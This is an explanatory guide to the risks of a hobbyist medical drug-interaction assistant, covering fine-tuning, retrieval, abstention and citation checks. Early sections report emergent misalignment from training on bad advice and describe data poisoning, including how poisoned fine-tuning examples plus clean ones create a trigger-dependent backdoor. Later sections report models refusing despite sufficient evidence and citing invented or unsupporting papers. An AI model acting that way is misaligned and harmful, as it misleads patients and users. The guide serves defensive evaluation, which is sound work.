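Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained open models on sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They then asked unrelated open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model mark the answers. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

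Wrong content in the training data, rather than fine-tuning itself, seems to cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice in several fields, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for publishers because a quick read of the data misses subtle errors.

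Researchers disagree about how often fine-tuning makes small models misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), models with 8 and 9 billion parameters showed negligible misalignment after training on an even mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversation.

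These results probably differ because the training differed. Turner and colleagues designed their data to produce the effect as strongly as possible, and every example was bad advice. The student's data would be mostly correct, with perhaps a few percent of errors, and in the GPT-4o experiments the damage depended on the fraction of incorrect data. A careful publisher is therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment by accident. A publisher who trains on scraped forum answers has more reason to worry, although GPT-4o became misaligned on natural human data only in limited circumstances. In the same experiments, 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model that had learned it from insecure computer code, which suggests a possible repair.

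### Poisoned data

Someone can also deliberately put bad examples into public data, which is called data poisoning. Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) simulated such an attack on models they trained from scratch. Replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a publisher who relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

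That experiment concerned the text used to train a base model, which an individual can do little about. Poisoned fine-tuning data is a more direct concern for a publisher. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned examples have little effect on their own but create a backdoor once the publisher adds clean examples of the same kind. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the user's message or the instructions contain a particular feature. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the poisoned examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7%, the same as in the untouched model. After the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instructions that had accompanied the poisoned examples and did not change under ordinary instructions.

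Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. When every example has the feature, training gives the model no signal that the odd behaviour depends on it. Once some examples lack both, the connection is easy to learn. A student who downloads an anonymous set of medical questions, trains a trial model on it, sees nothing odd and then mixes it with the drug-label pairs could produce a backdoor that neither step would reveal. The experiments used deliberately poisoned data and models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has reported such an attack on a hobbyist's medical assistant. Even so, the risk is a good reason to prefer data of known origin to carefully screened data of unknown origin.

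### What an individual can check cheaply

The most useful check is to ask the same safety questions before and after fine-tuning. The student could write 50 in an evening, covering dangerous combinations, requests about overdoses, questions outside pharmacy, and a few drugs that do not exist. The base model and the fine-tuned one should answer them under the same system prompt and settings, so that the student can compare the answers side by side. A confident answer about an invented drug is necessarily a guess. Any compressed copy the student plans to publish should answer the questions too. Fifty questions will reveal only large changes, but Qi and colleagues measured a large drop in safety.

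The student should also record where each training example came from, when, and which model or person wrote it. Drug labels downloaded from the regulator are a much safer source than a re-uploaded collection with no named author. A pharmacy student is well qualified to compare 100 random pairs with the original labels, which takes a few hours.

Jin and colleagues checked whether their training and test questions overlapped. None of their test claims matched a training claim word for word, but 558 of the 6,868 source articles behind the test (about 8%) also appeared in the training data. When they removed the affected questions and rescored their two models, accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, so the overlap had hardly affected the scores.

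Overlap between training and test data could matter much more for the student. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen appears in the labels of both drugs, so a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 of the 200 test questions repeat a fact from the training data in other words, and that the model gets 118 of those right. Since it got 184 right in total, it would have answered only 66 of the 80 new questions correctly, or 82.5%. The "92% accurate" on the demo page would then overstate how well the assistant answers questions about facts it wasn't trained on.

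Splitting the data by drug tests how the model handles drugs it wasn't trained on. A student could set aside every question-answer pair that mentions any of, say, 30 drugs, train on the rest, and test on those 30. Accuracy will probably drop sharply, because a small model can't work out an interaction it has never seen. The student can then count how often the model answers that it doesn't know and how often it makes something up. Those rates are a fair preview of what visitors will get when they ask about a drug missing from the training data.

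## How retrieval grounds an answer and where it fails

A search over medical papers should reduce this kind of guessing, because the program gives the model relevant text along with the question. The search also adds new places for an answer to go wrong. Following the visitor's question about ibuprofen and warfarin through the student's invented assistant shows where they are.

### From the collection to the answer

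The search can find only what is in the collection. PubMed holds more than 35 million records, and the student can either send each question to its live search or download some of the abstracts and search the copy. Suppose the student downloads 40,000 abstracts on drug interactions once and never updates them. If none of them covers taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the later steps will have no abstract on that combination to use.

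Journals will also have withdrawn some of these papers after publication, usually because of serious errors or fraud. The language model can't be relied on to recognise these retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of them as retracted, and all three were far larger than the student's model.

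Finished products miss retractions too. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers did not give fully correct answers for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of these tools search static databases that miss recent retractions, a weakness the student's downloaded copy shares.

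The program next cuts the documents into passages, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and a short passage is easier to match to a question. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used passages of up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and overlapped neighbouring passages by 50 tokens so that the cuts split fewer sentences. Most abstracts are short enough to stay whole. Drug labels and guidelines are longer, and a cut can separate a warning from the heading that names the drug. According to *SentryLine* (2026), which presents a system for questions about cancer care, earlier medical tools lose a guideline's structure in this way and can't detect when newer advice has replaced a recommendation.

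The program then ranks the passages for each question. Keyword search scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words such as "warfarin" more weight than common ones such as "safe". It works well for drug names, but a search for "Advil" will miss abstracts that say only "ibuprofen". Vector search uses another model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the question's list *q* with a passage's list *p* by their cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

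Vector search can connect Advil with ibuprofen, but it can also return passages that resemble a question without answering it. In an example from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), the question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used some of them in its answer.

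Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the best 30 or so passages and reorders them. Only the top few reach the language model. If the abstract reporting serious bleeding ranks sixth and the student's program sends only the top five, the language model never receives it.

The five abstracts then go into the prompt. Telling the model to use only the abstracts is the usual defence against invented facts, but it also makes an outdated abstract more dangerous. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed, 87 of them in medicine. They asked models about each case, then asked again with one outdated document in the prompt, and counted only questions the model had first answered correctly. The outdated document turned 30% of one open model's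 correct answers into wrong ones and 37% of another's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Even GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

Putting dates in the prompt helped little. When the text stated when the old advice had stopped applying, large models switched almost perfectly, but small models improved less. These experiments used a single document. In the student's assistant, four current abstracts might outweigh one old one, if the search finds them.

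Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can leave out a relevant passage or add facts from its training. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.1 8B cited only 27% of the relevant passages it received, and about a third of its references matched none of the retrieved passages. The model can also misread a study. For example, it may report that a substance reduced bleeding without mentioning that the study was in rats. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, but Kim and colleagues found a similar mistake. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose to see how the body handles the drug, but had not examined whether the dose was safe.

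### Measuring the search

A publisher can test the search separately from the answers. The two standard measures look at the first *k* passages that the search returns:

- precision at *k* = relevant passages in the top *k* ÷ *k*
- recall at *k* = relevant passages in the top *k* ÷ all relevant passages in the collection

Suppose four of the student's 40,000 abstracts deal with ibuprofen and warfarin, and the search returns five abstracts, including two of those four. Precision at 5 is 2/5, or 40%, and recall at 5 is 2/4, or 50%. If the student fetches ten abstracts instead and three are relevant, recall rises to 75% but precision falls to 30%, and the model has to pick out the three relevant ones.

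Recall is hard for one person to measure because it requires knowing every relevant abstract in the collection. The student can avoid this by picking 50 abstracts, writing a question that each one answers, and counting how often the search returns that abstract in its top five. Kim and colleagues instead listed the facts that an adequate answer must contain and counted how many appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages.

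### Which search method works best

Bal and Puhan compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions from BioASQ, a long-running question-answering competition. Each method returned ten passages from a collection of 40,181 drawn from PubMed. GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer and scored it from 0 to 1. Faithfulness means that the answer makes only claims the passages support, and answer relevance means that it addresses the question.

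| Search method | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Keyword and vector search combined | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Vector search, then re-ranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Vector search with three rephrased questions | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Vector search favouring varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
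| No passages | 0 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Averaged over the four measures, re-ranking scored 0.827 and plain vector search 0.822, a difference too small to matter. Rephrasing the question, which was meant to find more evidence, mostly added irrelevant passages. An individual publisher can therefore start with the simplest method and use the time saved to work on the collection. The experiment cost about $11 and ran on a laptop in five and a half hours.

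Bal and Puhan prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer only from the numbered excerpts, cite each claim, and write "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the excerpts fell short. They attribute the steady faithfulness scores of about 0.9 to this instruction. That is plausible, but they did not test a version without the instruction, and no human checked the scores.

In the bottom row, the faithfulness score of 0.978 means very little, because without passages there is nothing for an answer to contradict. Bal and Puhan take the low relevance score, 0.287, as evidence that the model can't answer such questions from its training. However, they describe the prompt as the same throughout. A model told to use only the documents should decline when it receives none, and a refusal would score badly for relevance.

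### Whether retrieval improves medical answers

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge the whole process, collecting 80,482 judgments. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from real patients and half were written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search covered about 55 million passages from PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia and returned the top 16.

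Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Results were slightly better for patients' questions, but a quarter of them still got no relevant passage. Bal and Puhan's precision figures are far higher, between 0.67 and 0.85. This is probably because their small collection came from the same benchmark as the questions, and because a language model, not a doctor, judged relevance. A student who tests a search on a similar collection is likely to get misleadingly high figures too.

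Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%. For Llama the share barely changed (39.5% to 38.5%), but its accuracy on 308 exam-style questions fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. This seems to be partly because models stay close to the passages even when the passages lack something important. When the search had missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama covered such facts less fully than it had without retrieval (39.4% against 46.7%). The student's model may well have learned from drug labels that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but it could leave the warning out if the five abstracts discuss only warfarin dosing.

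*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers a medical question correctly on its own, then changes to a wrong answer after receiving the retrieved documents. Average scores hide such cases. Across the paper's three sets of exam questions, ordinary retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.9% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 61.0%, and that of Qwen3 8B from 69.4% to 69.9%. A gain of half a point could mean that retrieval changed almost no answers, or that it corrected many and made nearly as many wrong. To find out which, a publisher has to compare the model's answers with and without retrieval, question by question.

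Better retrieval helps, especially for small models. Kim and colleagues searched with the model's own draft answer instead of the user's question, and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On five sets of exam questions, these changes raised Llama 3.1 8B's score 6.6 percentage points above its score without retrieval, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with ordinary retrieval than without it, and 1.0 point lower with the improved version. Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models tested. Strong models probably already hold most of the information in the passages, so irrelevant text can only make their answers worse. The student's 3-billion-parameter model has more to gain, and the filter is free to download, but more than a third of the passages cited in a later test of the improved version were still irrelevant.

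*PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) reports a similar result with live PubMed searches. GPT-4o scored 75.2% on PubMedQA, the questions about research abstracts, without any search, and 73.3% when it searched once and answered. Its score rose to 78.3%, about the level of human experts, when it first checked the titles and abstracts its search terms returned and revised the terms.

Exam scores also don't measure some benefits of retrieval. The publisher can replace an outdated document in minutes, while changing a fact inside the model requires more training, with uncertain results. A visitor can read the cited abstract. The publisher can also restrict the search to trusted sources, which the FDA also considers when deciding whether software for clinicians is a medical device. For drug interactions, current drug labels would be a better first collection than PubMed because they give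 direct warnings for human patients and carry a revision date. The student already has these labels from the training data.

Still, giving a model newer information doesn't reliably make its answers more current. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on current medical guidelines rose by 5.6 points with one set of search tools and fell by 3.15 with another. The likely cause was that the search sometimes retrieved the right guideline along with others that contradicted it. The student's claim of "Evidence-based drug interaction answers" therefore correctly describes the source of the text, but visitors will probably read it as a promise that the answers are reliable.

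### Leaving questions unanswered

An assistant that can decline to answer gives up some usefulness to avoid some errors. It shows the visitor an answer only if the answer's confidence score reaches a threshold, usually written τ, and otherwise says that it can't answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) calculates the score by splitting a claim into conditions and having a separate model rate how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one.

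Coverage is the share of questions an assistant answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If an assistant receives *N* questions and gives *C* correct and *E* wrong answers, its coverage is (C + E) / N and its selective risk is E / (C + E).

The threshold for answering should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, subtracts τ for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, or p − τ, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than τ. With τ at 0.5, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. With τ at 0.95, one wrong answer cancels 19 right ones, which seems a more realistic weighting for a visitor taking warfarin.

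*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives results with retrieval for Llama 3.2 3B, a model the size of the student's. The table converts them to figures per 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 553 | 263 | 184 |
| 0.15 | 539 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.30 | 517 | 145 | 338 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 withheld 154 more answers, of which 118 would have been wrong and 36 right. That was worthwhile, but about one in five of the remaining answers was still wrong. Reaching an acceptable error rate for questions about dangerous drug combinations would require a much higher threshold, which would leave many more visitors without an answer.

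How much accuracy an assistant gains by declining uncertain questions depends on its confidence score. The easiest score to use is the one the search already produces, which measures how well the passages match the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) found a re-ranker's score nearly useless for this purpose on questions with deliberately biased evidence, because the model was often wrong when the passages matched well. A scorer trained for the task did much better. Declining the least certain 20% of questions raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, and declining half raised it to 78.0%.

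An assistant can also withhold individual statements instead of the whole answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that kept about 96% of the essential claims. Of the claims it kept, 4.9% lacked support with a simple threshold and 2.6% with a fuller set of checks. Removing statements from an answer about medicines can itself be dangerous, because the missing statement may be the warning.

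Many hobbyists will have no score and will rely on an instruction like Bal and Puhan's. Models can then decline far too often. In one of Ning and colleagues' tests, the rate of refusals despite sufficient evidence was 63.3%, and special training only reduced it to 49.1%. After three failed rounds of searching, their system answers from what the model learned in training. The improved version that Kim and colleagues built does the same when its filter rejects every passage. This makes sense for an exam, but visitors to a public demo would assume the answer was based on the literature.

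### A minimum for one person

The student can meet a reasonable standard without money or a team. The demo page should name the collection and give its date, for example "40,000 PubMed abstracts on drug interactions, downloaded on 1 December 2026", so that a pharmacist knows which recent papers the assistant can't have found. The student should refresh the copy on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and change the date each time. When a label or guideline has a new version, the student should remove the old one from the collection, because models are bad at working out from dates which advice still applies. PubMed's indexing terms also mark whether a study involved humans or animals, so the student can leave out studies done only in animals.

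Retraction checks can run at the same time. PubMed labels retracted articles, and Retraction Watch, a project that tracks them, has a public database. A short program can look up every stored paper in both and delete the retracted ones. It should rely on these records rather than the papers' text. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes an AI research tool that summarized a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction, although "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the text.

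The student also has to test whether the assistant declines when it should, using questions that the collection can't answer. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) reports a pilot test with 25 questions on subjects that its five documents covered. A second model judged all 200 claims in the answers to be supported, but the test can't show what the system would do with a question outside those documents.

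The student could instead remove every abstract that mentions warfarin and ask about ibuprofen and warfarin again. The correct response is now that the assistant found no evidence, with a reminder that this doesn't mean the combination is safe. Testing 50 such questions and 50 that the collection can answer would show how often the assistant guesses and how often it declines unnecessarily. If the student sets a threshold for answering, they should choose it using half of the questions and check it on the other half, because the share of questions an assistant answers can change on new ones. The student should also run the answerable questions with the search switched off, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and repeat the comparison whenever the model, the search or the collection changes.

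If the assistant still guesses too often, a fixed rule can prevent some of the guesses. Before running the model, the program can check whether any retrieved passage names both drugs, using a list that matches brand names to ingredients. If none does, the program skips the model and shows the visitor a message that it found nothing on the combination.

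## Checking that citations exist and support the claim

When the search finds something, the hypothetical assistant answers with an average of three PubMed citations, or about 3,000 a month, and the student has checked none of them. A visitor who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin will probably take the citations as proof that the answer comes from the literature. A short program can check in seconds whether a cited paper exists. Checking whether the paper supports the sentence takes judgement, and current models with a search tool cite papers that don't support the sentence much more often than papers that don't exist.

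### Three kinds of hallucinated citation

An invented reference names a paper that doesn't exist. A garbled reference names a real paper but gets details wrong, such as the year or identifier. An unsupported citation correctly identifies a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches its title, authors, identifier, venue and year. A checker that uses this definition catches invented and garbled references but misses all unsupported citations.

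Without a search, a model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, one likely fragment at a time. Surnames, journal names and title phrases follow patterns, so the reference looks right even when the paper doesn't exist. Nobody can work out a paper's PubMed ID (the number PubMed gives each record) or most DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers register for articles) from the title, so the model has either memorised the identifier or is guessing.

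In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi tested how often language models get references wrong or invent them (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). They switched off web search in GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, asked each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care, and told the models not to make anything up. Of the 300 references, 165 (55%) contained an error and 85 (28%) were wholly invented. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Error rates were lowest on subjects with large clinical trials and highest on thinly studied ones, though ten references per model and topic is too few to be sure of the pattern. If the pattern holds, models are most likely to invent papers on thinly studied subjects such as rare drug combinations.

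Garbled references often come from real information that the model reproduces inaccurately. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model drafting an update to a lymphoma guideline repeatedly swapped papers' first and last authors. It also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies.

With retrieval, the correct identifiers are already in the prompt and the model only has to copy them, but small models sometimes fail to do so. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 7 billion parameters ten abstracts for each of 908 questions and asked it to cite their PubMed IDs. It produced 26 IDs that were not among those provided, and 165 of its answers had no citations. After fine-tuning on several thousand example answers from GPT-4 Turbo, it produced 3 such IDs and 5 answers without citations.

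The student can prevent both faults without any training. The program numbers the five abstracts, and the model cites them by number. The program then prints the reference from the PubMed record for each number from 1 to 5 and deletes any other number. Every citation on the page then correctly identifies a real paper.

Even when a cited source exists, it may not support the claim, because the model can attach a real abstract to a sentence that comes partly from its training, or misread the abstract. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a model with web search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic machines, which use less energy.

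### Chatbots asked for references

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, tested the free versions of five chatbots in the second half of 2025. They gave each chatbot the abstracts of 40 articles from four leading medical journals and asked for ten related references per article, with identifiers, for a total of 2,000 references. They then looked up every reference by hand.

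The chatbots supplied a correct DOI for 624 of the 2,000 references and a correct PubMed ID for 372. Of the references, 47.8% were "complete misses", earning no points for their DOI, PubMed ID, Google Scholar link or relevance. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. Some complete misses may be real papers, since a real paper with wrong identifiers also scores nothing unless the original article cited it. Gao and colleagues also asked each chatbot to confirm its identifiers, but this didn't seem to help. A publisher should therefore look identifiers up in a database instead of asking the model to check them.

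Newer chatbots do better but still make mistakes. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* tested 2026 versions and found that 71 of ChatGPT's 90 references were real articles and 46 matched the record exactly. For Grok, 82 were real and 71 matched exactly.

### Whether the source backs the claim

The best-known test of citation support is SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. It generates common medical questions, collects each model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and has a language model judge whether the sources back each statement. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer backs it, and an answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are supported.

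Wu and colleagues ran seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

These figures depend on a language model's judgement, so the team compared its judgements with doctors'. In an earlier round with five models, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Stanford HAI also reports that in that round, GPT-4 with web search fully backed only 30% of its answers to questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, but did much better on questions based on medical reference pages. Questions to the student's demo will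 mostly resemble the Reddit ones.

Newer models have superseded all seven that Wu and colleagues tested. For *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 patient questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and August 2026, asking for references each time. Ekenci and Altan found no invented references, and the share of sources from authoritative publishers rose from 77% to 97%. The share that fully supported their claims rose only from 80% to 86%. Six of the 228 sources in 2026 did not support the claim at all. For example, ChatGPT cited a study of two doses of radiotherapy to support a comparison between radiotherapy and surveillance (regular check-ups instead of immediate treatment).

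Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set a stricter test for 14 models. Each model answered 222 questions from sections of four clinical guidelines and had to follow every claim with a word-for-word supporting quotation. The table gives the share of all claims that passed each check, for six of the models. For the last column, another model searched the same guideline sections for evidence the quotation had left out.

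| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Quotation backs at least part | Quotation backs all of it | Backed somewhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
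| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 supports nearly all of its claims or about a third of them, depending on the measure. Most of the gap comes from small details that the quoted passages don't include. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted gave the dose and not the week. The guideline text often contained the missing detail, so Opus 5 was usually quoting too little rather than making things up. Publishers could report "98% of claims cited" or "37% of claims fully supported" for the same assistant, so a model card should state which measure it uses.

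The three weakest models in the table are lightweight, and they made more basic errors: leaving claims uncited, putting all the citations at the end, or altering the quotations. The student's model is probably smaller than any of the 14, and a free demo that prints citations may do no better. Zhang and colleagues call their setup close to a best case, because the answer was always somewhere in the guidelines. A stricter instruction, requiring the quotation to support every point of the sentence, improved most models somewhat and is easy to add.

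### A small model as a checker

A publisher can't pay doctors to read thousands of citations, and running the largest commercial models over them gets expensive. Jin and colleagues built their small claim-checking models for this job. The models score each claim from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and explain the score.

Jin and colleagues used a citation verifier to test whether the requested citation format affects how often models hallucinate. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each answered 40 medical questions under seven instructions. Five asked for standard reference styles, one for PubMed IDs alone and one for DOIs alone. A program then tried to match each citation to a PubMed record, and the verifier judged the matches.

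In the styles common in medical journals (NLM, AMA and Vancouver), 61% to 83% of citations led to a PubMed record. In APA and MLA, which are more common in other fields, 45% to 50% did. Part of that gap may come from the matching program rather than the models, since a real paper is harder to match when it is cited in an unfamiliar layout.

When the models gave only PubMed IDs, every ID led to a record, but the verifier found that 96% of GPT-4o's matched citations and 86% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. Almost any plausible ID belongs to some paper. For a claim about skin moisturisers, GPT-5 cited the ID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. Finding a record for an ID is therefore of little use until someone compares the title.

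GPT-5 was not clearly more reliable than GPT-4o. With the five standard styles, 45% to 53% of its matched citations failed to support the claim, against 43% to 56% for GPT-4o. When asked for DOIs, GPT-5 had a much lower failure rate (48% against more than 80%), which Jin and colleagues attribute to better memorisation. The bigger difference was in length, with GPT-5 making 19 to 36 claims per answer, GPT-4o 5 to 7, and human experts about 10. GPT-5's answers therefore contained more supported claims than GPT-4o's, up to about eight each, but also many more unsupported ones for a reader to pick out. These models seem to have cited from memory, so the same rates should not be expected from an assistant that can search.

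### Whether unsupported statements cluster

If a share *s* of an assistant's statements is supported, and each statement's chance of failing doesn't depend on the others, an answer with *n* statements is fully supported with probability sⁿ. For GPT-4o with web search, *s* was about 0.7, so an answer with two statements would be fully supported 49% of the time, one with five 17% of the time, and one with seven 8% of the time.

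Wu and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, answers would need to contain only about two statements each to produce this result. GPT-4o wrote five to seven claims per answer in tests by Jin and colleagues, and there is no obvious reason to expect far fewer here. The errors therefore almost certainly cluster, with several in some answers and none in many others. Differences in length explain some of the gap between the observed share and the share expected from independent errors, because short answers are more likely to be fully supported and long ones contribute more of the statements, but they probably don't explain all of it.

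A likely cause is the search. If it misses the right paper, every sentence in that answer loses its support at once.

Suppose each answer has three citations and 80% of the student's citations support their claims. If errors were independent, all three citations would hold up in 51% of answers (0.8³). If errors clustered completely, all three would hold up in 80% of answers and all three would fail in the other 20%. In the second case, declining to answer when the assistant's search had failed would remove most of the bad citations and few good ones. To find out which case applies, the student needs to check every citation in a sample of answers, because checking one citation per answer would give 80% in both cases.

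### Correcting for a verifier's mistakes

A verifier makes mistakes, so the share of citations it flags can differ from the share that are unsupported. Its accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the share of unsupported citations it flags, and specificity, the share of supported citations it passes.

Suppose the student writes 200 test questions and collects 600 citations, of which 120 (20%) are in fact unsupported. The verifier has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

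| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Supported citations | 48 | 432 | 480 |
| Total | 144 | 456 | 600 |

The verifier flags 144 of the 600, or 24%. To recover the true rate, the student can use a formula that epidemiologists have long applied to imperfect medical tests and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

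true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20.

With this verifier, the uncorrected figure is too high when fewer than a third of the citations are unsupported and too low when more than a third are. If only 5% were unsupported, the verifier would still flag 13.5%, most of them wrongly, and a good assistant would look much worse than it is. If the verifier flags fewer than 10%, which is its false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the same correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero.

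The correction also magnifies errors, especially when the verifier is weak, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the student would divide by 0.2, so a two-point error in the flagged rate would become a ten-point error in the corrected estimate.

The student has to estimate the verifier's sensitivity and specificity by labelling citations by hand. Suppose the verifier flags 40 of 50 unsupported citations and passes 45 of 50 supported ones. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30% for the true rate of unsupported citations. About three quarters of that uncertainty comes from the 50 supported citations. Labelling another 100 supported citations would narrow the interval to about 12% to 28% if the verifier passed the same share of them.

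But if the student read 100 random citations without the verifier and found 20 unsupported, the interval would be about 13% to 29%. For a single estimate, one person is better off reading the citations. The verifier is more useful afterwards, for rechecking hundreds of answers each time the model or the collection changes and for choosing which to read first.

Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for the student's own labels. The verifier that Košprdić and colleagues trained scored 0.88 out of 1 on questions like its training data, but 0.44 on a set of COVID-19 claims. Accuracy figures are still useful for roughly correcting research results. If GPT-4's 88% agreement with doctors applied equally to supported and unsupported statements, the 30% unsupported rate for GPT-4o with web search would correspond to about 24%.

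### A checking procedure for one person

The demo keeps no text, so the student has to run these checks on answers to test questions before release, and again after each change.

1. Look up every identifier. The program requests the record from PubMed and compares its title with the one in the answer. In an assistant with retrieval, it also checks that the paper was among those the search returned. This finds invented and garbled references, and its results need no correction.
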